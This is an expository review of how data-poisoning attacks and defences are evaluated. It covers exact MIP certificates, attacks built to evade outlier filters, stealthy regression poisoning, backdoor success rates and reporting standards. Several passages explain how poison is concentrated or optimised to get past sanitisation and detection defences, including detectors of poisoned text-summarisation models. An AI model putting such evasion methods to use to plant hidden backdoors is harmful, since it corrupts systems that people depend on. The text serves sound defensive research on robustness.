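*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids this looseness by describing the poison, every training step and the final test in a single mathematical program. In the one-parameter example, such a program would include the equations θ₁ = 0.125z and θ₂ = 0.5θ₁ + 0.125z, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameter's values after the first and second steps. The same z and θ₁ appear throughout, so the solver finds the true maximum of 0.1875.

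For a classifier, the first part of the program describes the permitted poison. Each training example has a variable sᵢ, which is 1 if the attacker alters it and 0 otherwise. If the attacker may alter n examples and change each feature by at most r, the constraints are

$$x_i - r s_i \;\le\; \tilde{x}_i \;\le\; x_i + r s_i, \qquad \sum_i s_i \le n,$$

where xᵢ is the original example and x̃ᵢ the version used in training. When sᵢ is 0, the two must be equal. Similar constraints allow label flips or the replacement of whole examples.

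The second part contains the equations for training. Each step has the form

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \frac{\alpha}{|B_t|}\sum_{i \in B_t} g_{t,i},$$

where α is the step size, B_t is the batch of examples used at step t, and g_{t,i} is the gradient for example i. The hinge loss needs a further 0/1 variable for each example at each step, to indicate whether the example has a positive loss and therefore a gradient. Since the program treats both the weights and the training data as unknowns, it contains products of unknowns and is quadratic.

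The last part gives each test example a 0/1 variable for its predicted class. The solver then looks for the values that produce the most test errors.

Any values that satisfy all the constraints describe a real attack, since they specify a permitted poison set and the model that results from it. To bound the number of errors that any attack could cause, the solver relaxes some constraints, for instance by allowing a label to be half flipped. Relaxing constraints cannot lower the maximum number of errors, so the relaxed maximum, called a dual bound, is a certificate that no permitted attack can cause more errors than that.

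Suppose there are 40 test points and the solver has found an attack that causes eight errors. The maximum is 9.6 errors when fractional flips are allowed, so no real attack can cause more than nine. The worst-case accuracy A* is therefore either 77.5% (31 of 40 correct) or 80% (32 of 40).

To narrow the range, the solver splits the problem into two cases, one where the attacker flips the first label and one where the attacker doesn't. If the maximum without the flip is 7.8, the solver can discard that case, because it already has an attack that causes eight errors. If the maximum with the flip is 8.7, no attack in that case can cause more than eight errors. The certificate's limit now matches the eight errors the attack causes, so A* is exactly 80%.

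Large problems may need an enormous number of such divisions, so Sosnin and colleagues improved both bounds. The certificate requires limits on the score that the trained model could give each test point. Finding these separately for 40 test points would take 80 optimisation problems. Sosnin and colleagues instead solve two problems for a single artificial input that can stand in for any test point, which leaves more time for each problem. They also describe the clean and substituted data separately when the attacker can replace whole examples, so that the wide range of possible replacements doesn't loosen the limits for clean examples.

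The method also uses a local search to find better attacks. The search swaps a few poisoned labels for clean ones, retrains many candidate models in parallel and keeps any improvement. In a test on 80 flowers from the Iris dataset, with up to eight arbitrary replacements, the tighter limits improved the certificate faster but had little effect on the attack. The local search quickly found strong attacks, which greatly shortened the time needed to prove that one of them was optimal.

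### Worst cases computed within an hour

All the models in these experiments have a single linear layer. The datasets contain 80 to 320 training examples, and each problem has a one-hour time limit on eight processor threads.

The clearest measurement of a worst case comes from 100 training points in two classes shaped like interlocking half-moons. A straight line can't separate the classes, so Sosnin and colleagues gave the linear classifier nine features calculated from each point's two coordinates. The attacker could flip labels to cause as many errors as possible on 40 test points.

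The solver proved that its attack was optimal for budgets of up to five flips, so the gap between attack and certificate was zero and A* was known exactly for that training run. The problem was the size described earlier, with about 75 million possible sets of five labels. For up to about four flips, the local search could sometimes prove optimality by trying every set. With six flips there are 1.19 billion sets, and the solver ran out of time.

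When the solver ran out of time, it still returned an attack and a valid certificate, so the worst case lay between the two. Sosnin and colleagues plot the certified accuracies but don't list the values. Earlier methods that follow training step by step gave a certified accuracy of 0% in every setting the researchers considered.

They attribute this to smaller datasets than in the earlier work. One likely reason is that poison can make up a large part of each batch. In the Iris experiment, a method that treats each step separately has to allow for all eight poisoned examples in every batch of 20, although each example appears in only one batch per pass through the data. The full program instead keeps track of which examples the attacker altered.

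Another experiment used 320 records of diabetes patients and a linear model that predicts disease progression. The attacker could change 50 target values by up to 0.5 to raise the total loss throughout training. The optimal attack made the training loss swing up and down instead of settling. This is a worst case for training, but it doesn't determine the worst test accuracy.

The mathematics covers ReLU networks, but they would require much larger optimization programs because each neuron needs a 0/1 variable every time a training example is used. A network with 100 ReLU neurons would need 6 million of these variables for one pass through MNIST, while the hinge losses in the Iris experiment needed 320 for all four passes.

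### When an attack and a certificate can be compared

The exact method requires a fixed random seed and data order, and each poisoned example must replace the original in the same batch. The method therefore finds the worst case for one training run, against an attacker who knows the seed.

Suppose one poison set lowers accuracy to 60% with the first of two seeds and to 80% with the second, while another lowers it to 80% with the first and 60% with the second. If no other set does more damage, the exact worst case is 60% for each seed. But an attacker who must choose the poison before knowing the seed can lower the average accuracy only to 70%. Averaging the two exact results gives 60%, which is lower than the true worst-case average of 70%.

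Partition aggregation's certificates can't be paired with attacks on an ordinary network, mainly because they apply to a different learner, the vote of many networks that are each trained on a small part of the data. The vote can guarantee part of its accuracy, but it starts from a much lower accuracy than an ordinary network. The CIFAR-10 ensemble with 50 parts gets about 70% right without any poison, while the ResNet-9 network still got 78% right under the metagradient attack.

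Attacks and certificates also involve very different budgets. The metagradient attack replaced 1,000 of 40,000 images, which counts as 2,000 changes because each replacement is a deletion and an insertion. An ensemble that splits the data into k parts can withstand at most k/2 changes, so it would need at least 4,000 parts to certify any prediction against all attacks of that size. Each part would contain about ten images, or one per class.

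For the half-moon classifier, the attack and the certificate apply to the same model, seed and budget, and there is no gap between them for up to five flips. The 2017 certificate for a linear classifier of ones and sevens also applied to the same learner as its attacks, but left a gap of at least three percentage points. Interval methods could in principle give a lower limit for the ResNet-9 network, but if the intervals were too wide, the range for A* would still be 0% to 78%.

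## Comparing models and defences by accuracy under attack

Accuracy under a heuristic attack can rank models in the wrong order. For example, two image classifiers might each have 92% accuracy after clean training. Under the same attack with the same budget, model A has 85% accuracy and model B has 80%, but the most damaging poison within that budget would lower A to 60% and B only to 75%. Both measurements are valid upper bounds on worst-case accuracy, but A appears more robust because the attack lowered its accuracy by only 7 of a possible 32 points, compared with 12 of 17 for B.

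Write a for a model's accuracy under attack and g for the further loss that the best attack would cause. The worst-case accuracy is a − g, so A is more robust than B exactly when

$$g_A - g_B < a_A - a_B.$$

Here the gaps are 25 and 5 points, a difference of 20, while A's measured lead is only 5. Ranking models by accuracy under attack therefore requires assuming that the attack comes about equally close to the optimum on both. The assumption doesn't have to hold exactly, since a measured lead of 30 points would be misleading only if the gaps differed by at least 30.

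We can't determine either gap from the attack itself. A certificate can sometimes settle the comparison. If one guaranteed A an accuracy above 80%, A would be the more robust model, because the attack has already lowered B's accuracy to 80%. Without a certificate, we have to judge how well the attack suits each model. The premise is especially doubtful when one model has a defence that the attack doesn't account for.

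### Attacks designed around outlier removal

A simple defence is to discard unusual-looking points before training. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five versions on linear classifiers. Each removed 5% of the points in every class:

- The L2 and slab defences are the two filters of Steinhardt and colleagues. L2 uses the distance to the class centre, and slab uses only the distance along the line between the centres.
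- The loss defence trains a model on all the data and removes the points that it fits worst.
- The SVD defence finds a few directions that account for most of the variation in the data and removes points that lie far outside them.
- The k-NN defence removes points that are far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

All five defences looked sound because none of the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tried could evade them. But many attackers had designed their poisoned data without considering defences, so it often lay far from the clean data.

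The new attacks work on different principles, one of which is to concentrate the poison. If an attacker puts six copies of a point in the same place, each has five neighbours at distance zero, and the k-NN defence keeps them all, however far they are from the clean data. A tight group also pulls the model and the main directions of variation towards itself, which helps it get past the loss and SVD defences. Concentration doesn't have to weaken the attack. For SVMs and logistic regression with two classes, Koh and colleagues prove that an attacker who can produce a given model with some set of poison points can also produce it with the same number or fewer, placed at two locations, one per class. The proof assumes that the permitted points form a fixed, convex region and that a point can be copied a fractional number of times.

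Concentrating the poisoned points doesn't help them get past the L2 and slab defences, because 3% poison barely moves the class centres. But this also lets the attacker predict which points these defences will keep, and search only among those.

The loss defence is harder to plan for because the model it uses depends on the poison. Koh and colleagues therefore choose a "decoy", a model that has high test error but fits the clean training data fairly well. They then use only poison that the decoy fits well. If training ends near the decoy, the poison has a low loss and the defence keeps it.

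An attack counted as successful only if it did substantial damage under all five defences. With 3% poison, the best attack raised an SVM's error from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB reviews. The earlier attack by Steinhardt and colleagues, even with some of the improvements, had produced only 10% error on Enron under the loss defence. Relying on it would therefore have understated the possible error under that defence by almost 14 points. The attacker in these experiments knew the test set, so the error on new emails might be somewhat lower.

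The new attacks can also underestimate a model's vulnerability. When Koh and colleagues added 30% poison to the MNIST ones and sevens, one version of their gradient attack raised the error by 1.1 percentage points. A version that recalculated the filters' boundaries during the search raised it by 7.5 points, while the specialised attack of Steinhardt and colleagues had raised it by 39. Koh and colleagues suggest that poor tuning or a limitation of gradient methods at high budgets could explain the difference.

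### Success rates under standard conditions

Differences in test conditions can be as misleading as a weak attack. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) reproduced four attacks on image classifiers in roughly their original set-ups, then changed one condition at a time. The attacks were targeted and backdoor attacks, so the figures are success rates.

Feature Collision alters training images until the network's features for them nearly match those of the target image. Convex Polytope surrounds the target's features with those of several poison images. The other two attacks plant backdoors. Each success rate is a percentage of 100 trials, with a standard error of up to five percentage points.

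| Test conditions | Feature Collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-Label Backdoor | Hidden Trigger Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Normalised and randomly altered images, standard training algorithm | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4 | 88 | 80 | 18 |
| Pixel changes of at most 8/255 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Pretraining on a different dataset | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
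| Victim's architecture unknown to the attacker | 4 | 16 | 86 | 2 |

Convex Polytope's rate in the second row is 12% in the paper's appendix but 19% in its main text. Two entries match the original rates because the original tests already met that condition. The original Convex Polytope test used ResNet-18, and the original Clean-Label Backdoor test attacked a different network from the one used to make the poison.

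ResNet-18 is probably not very hard to poison, although Feature Collision's results alone suggest that it is. Convex Polytope had an 88% success rate on the same architecture, in a different set-up.

Changing the number of training images could even reverse the attacks' ranking by success rate. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poison at 1% of the data and increased the dataset from 500 to 50,000 images. Convex Polytope fell from 100% to 26%, while Feature Collision rose from 46% to 78% and the Clean-Label Backdoor from 6% to 92%.

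They then built a standard benchmark with the same targets, starting images and pixel limits for every attack. In one task, the victim takes a network pretrained on other images and trains only its last layer on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. When the attacker knew the pretrained network, Feature Collision succeeded in 22% of trials and Convex Polytope in 33% (the appendix gives 16% and 24%), while a newer attack, Bullseye Polytope, succeeded in 85%. Testing with only the two older attacks, which the paper describes as the most cited of the preceding two years, would have made the same victim look far more robust.

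Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell to 8.5% when the attacker didn't know the victim's network. Such a drop may partly reflect a poor choice of attack. With 250 poison images, Feature Collision succeeded in 17% of trials against unknown networks. Its success rate rose to 69% when the attacker optimised the poison against several architectures at once.

The attacker's knowledge also complicates comparisons between models. In a task where the victim trained from scratch, an attack called Witches' Brew succeeded in 45% of trials against ResNet-18, 25% against MobileNetV2 and 8% against VGG11. The attacker had access only to a ResNet-18, so these results don't show that VGG11 is the most robust of the three. A fair ranking would require poison optimised separately for each network.

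All these rates are averages over random targets. According to *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, such averages hide an attack's worst-case effectiveness, and evaluations should focus on the targets that are hardest to poison. An average of 50% could mean that the attack succeeds half the time on every target, or that it always succeeds on half the targets and never on the rest.

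### Attacks optimised for stealth

Regression models predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, built an attack on such models that avoids suspicious-looking poison without knowing which defence the victim uses. The attacker maximises

$$\alpha L - (1-\alpha)R,$$

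where L is the model's error on validation data, R is the risk of detection, and α sets how much the attacker cares about damage. Both terms are rescaled versions of the original quantities, because otherwise one can swamp the other.

To calculate R, the attacker draws two lines parallel to the clean regression line, one above it and one below, each at a vertical distance of σ, the standard deviation of the clean errors. For a single poison point at a vertical distance r from the clean line, the penalty is proportional to (r² − σ²)². This expression is zero on either parallel line, σ⁴ on the clean line and 64σ⁴ at three standard deviations from it. A stealthy attacker therefore places poison about as far from the clean line as ordinary noisy data.

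Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested three defences. TRIM repeatedly fits the model to the points with the smallest errors, Huber regression limits the influence of large errors, and SEVER removes points with unusual gradients. The tests covered four datasets, with poison making up as much as 45% of the training data, and averaged ten random splits. They measured each defence by its gain,

$$\frac{E_{\text{undefended}} - E_{\text{defended}}}{E_{\text{undefended}}} \times 100\%,$$

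where E is the test error. If a defence raises the error from 0.20 to 0.25, its gain is −25%.

When stealth dominated the attacker's objective (α = 0.1), most defences made linear models do worse than undefended ones trained on the same poisoned data (a negative gain). Even when the attacker ignored stealth (α = 1), some defences helped only when less than about 15% of the data was poisoned. The researchers found similar weaknesses in small neural networks.

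Some of this harm may come from the defences' settings. The researchers set the defences that need a fixed rejection rate to discard 40% of the data, to allow for the largest attacks. When only 15% of the data is poison, this removes at least 29% of the clean points. A lower rate might work better, but a defender rarely knows the right one.

A defence can have a negative gain under a stealthy attack and still be useful. Suppose an undefended model has an error of 0.9 under an aggressive attack and 0.3 under a stealthy one, while the defended model has errors of 0.2 and 0.4. The gain under the stealthy attack is −33%, but the defence lowers the highest error found from 0.9 to 0.4. To compare the two models, we need the strongest known attack on each, and these attacks may use different poison. The case against a defence is stronger when it also does worse than no defence under the aggressive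 attack, as some defences did at higher budgets.

The same concern applies to BayesClean, a defence that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose. It rejects points that lie far from its predictions relative to its uncertainty, and it outperformed most other defences when more than 20–30% of the data was poison. But the attacker didn't optimise the poison against BayesClean. Someone who knew its rejection rule could look for poison that the rule would accept, and BayesClean's advantage might then shrink.

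### Defences that obstruct the search

A defence can reduce the damage by removing harmful poison or limiting its effect on training. It can also lower the measured damage by making harmful poison harder for the heuristic attack to find.

Suppose the victim's software rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels. A tiny change to a poison image then usually disappears after rounding, so the gradient is zero, the attacker's search never leaves its starting point, and measured accuracy stays high. But if the attacker ignores the rounding during the search and lets the software round the finished images, the poison may do nearly as much damage as it would without the defence.

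Something similar happens with the hinge loss, although nobody intends it as a defence. The loss consists of two straight pieces, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The Hessian then contains only the penalty on large weights, and the attacker's formula leaves out how the other training points respond when the model shifts. Koh and colleagues found that this can easily trap the search. For the attacker's calculations, they replaced the loss for a score s, with positive scores meaning correct predictions, by

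$$\delta \log\!\big(1 + e^{(1-s)/\delta}\big),$$

which is smooth but approaches the hinge loss as δ shrinks. The victim still trains on the ordinary hinge loss. With this change, concentrated poison and better handling of whole-number word counts, their gradient attack raised the error on Enron to more than 20%. The basic version had never exceeded 10%.

Several tests can help separate a robust learner from an obstructed search.

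One test is an adaptive attack, which the attacker optimises anew against the defence. Such a test can also provide evidence for a defence, as it did for Multi-Krum, a rule that discards gradients far from the others. Bouaziz and colleagues produced poison images whose gradients got past the rule, and some of their attacks succeeded, but they still found that the rule improved robustness overall and reduced performance only slightly.

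*Adaptive* can also describe a weaker kind of attack, one designed by hand around a defence's assumptions. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) tests such an attack against two defences for models that summarise text. One defence looks for training examples with unusual influence on the model, and the other checks the finished model for signs of poisoning. The attack spread the poison evenly across levels of influence, which reduced the share of poisoned examples that the first defence found from 90.4% to 73.8%. The second defence still detected every poisoned model, but their average score was 8.1, close to the detection threshold of 7.5. An attacker who searched for poison that lowered both defences' scores might bring the second score below its threshold.

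Trying several starting points can show whether a search gets stuck, but a few may miss the worst case. If only one start in twenty leads to the most damaging poison, ten starts have a 40% chance of finding it, and fifty have a 92% chance. Similar results from ten starts are therefore weak evidence that no more damaging poison exists.

Another check is to increase the search effort. If the damage is still growing when the search stops, the result understates what the attack can do, but if the damage has levelled off, the search may have either reached the optimum or become stuck. Total computing time is a poor measure of an attack's strength. To reach 17% error on Enron, Koh and colleagues' gradient attack took 286 minutes with a graphics processor, while their KKT attack, which aims for a decoy, took 27 seconds without one.

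An attacker can also prepare poison on an easier model and transfer it. The metagradient attack damaged a standard network this way, because the network's own gradients were hard to use. If transferred poison does more harm than poison optimised directly against the defended model, the direct search has failed. If it does little harm, the result is ambiguous, because poison often depends on details of the model it was made for. On Enron, Koh and colleagues made the penalty on large weights ten times weaker than the attacker expected. Under the L2 defence, the error caused by the gradient attack fell below 10%, while another of their attacks still caused 22%. Testing with the gradient attack alone would have made a weaker penalty look like a good defence.

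Finally, researchers can run the attack on small problems with known optima, such as the half-moon classifier that Sosnin and colleagues solved exactly. If an attack achieves 95% of the greatest possible damage without a defence but only 40% with it, the defence is obstructing the search, and part of the apparent improvement isn't real. An attack that achieves an equal share of the possible damage in both cases passes the test, though it may still fail on larger models.

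All these tests can show that a search was poor, but they can't prove that it was good enough, except on the small problems where the optimum is known.

### The case for heuristic comparisons

Despite these problems, heuristic attacks reveal real failures. An error of 24% on Enron shows that none of the five outlier filters is adequate protection by itself, and a better attack could only strengthen this conclusion.

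Heuristic attacks are also useful when a company wants to know how much damage an attacker could do with a week of computing time and published methods. Worst-case accuracy doesn't measure this, because it may depend on a poison that nobody can find. The strongest heuristic attack within those limits gives a reasonable estimate of the threat, provided the company doesn't present it as the worst case.

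Comparisons are more convincing when several strong attacks agree, especially if they search in different ways. On Enron with 3% poison, Koh and colleagues' three attacks produced errors of 18.3%, 22.5% and 23.7%. The second and third attacks used the same decoys and could have missed the same damaging models, which makes the agreement less convincing. Large differences are also safer to interpret than small ones. In tests by Suya, Zhang and colleagues, poison did far more damage on Enron than on MNIST ones and sevens. That order would reverse only if the attacks had missed about 30 more points of damage on MNIST than on Enron.

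One objection is that future attackers may have better search methods. Within a year, Lu and colleagues more than doubled the damage they could do to ResNet-18, and the KKT attack reached the same error as the gradient attack in less than 1% of the time. An estimate based on a week of computing can therefore become outdated even if computers don't get faster. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) describes an "arms race" in which even the latest defences provide no guarantees, and proposes certificates as an alternative.

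This objection is more serious when the victim keeps collecting new data. Poison has to enter the data before training ends, so an attack invented next year can't harm a model trained this year. But a developer who collects new web pages for every model will face the methods available each time. Some attackers may also have better methods than the published ones.

### What a report must state

Readers can use a figure for accuracy under attack only if they know how the researchers obtained it. A report should state:

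- The learner, including any data cleaning, the architecture, the training algorithm and random changes to the training images. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' tests, a different architecture alone lowered one attack's success rate from 92% to 4%.
- The budget, both as a number of examples and as a share, with the size of the clean dataset. The report should also say whether the attacker adds or replaces examples and whether the share refers to the clean or the final set.
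- The permitted inputs and labels, such as valid pixel values, a maximum change to each image or unchanged labels.
- The attacker's knowledge of the training data, the model, the defence, the random seed and the test set.
- The search effort, including the attacks tried, starting points, search steps, full training runs and computing time. If the researchers selected the best of several poison sets, they should say which data they used to choose it.
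- The number of seeds for the final training runs and the spread of the results, separately from the number of seeds used in the search.
- The clean accuracy of the same learner, with any defence switched on. A defended model that falls from 80% to 78% loses less accuracy than an undefended one that falls from 95% to 82%, but it is still less accurate under attack.

In an invented example, researchers might report that they trained ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on 50,000 images, with random flips and no data cleaning. The attacker knew everything except the test set and the seeds, and added 1,500 images, or 2.9% of the final training set, with valid pixel values and any labels. The search used 20 starting points with 500 steps each, retrained the network at every step, and selected the poison using validation data. Over ten new training runs, average accuracy was 81.2%, with a standard deviation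 of 0.4 points, compared with 94.9% without poison.
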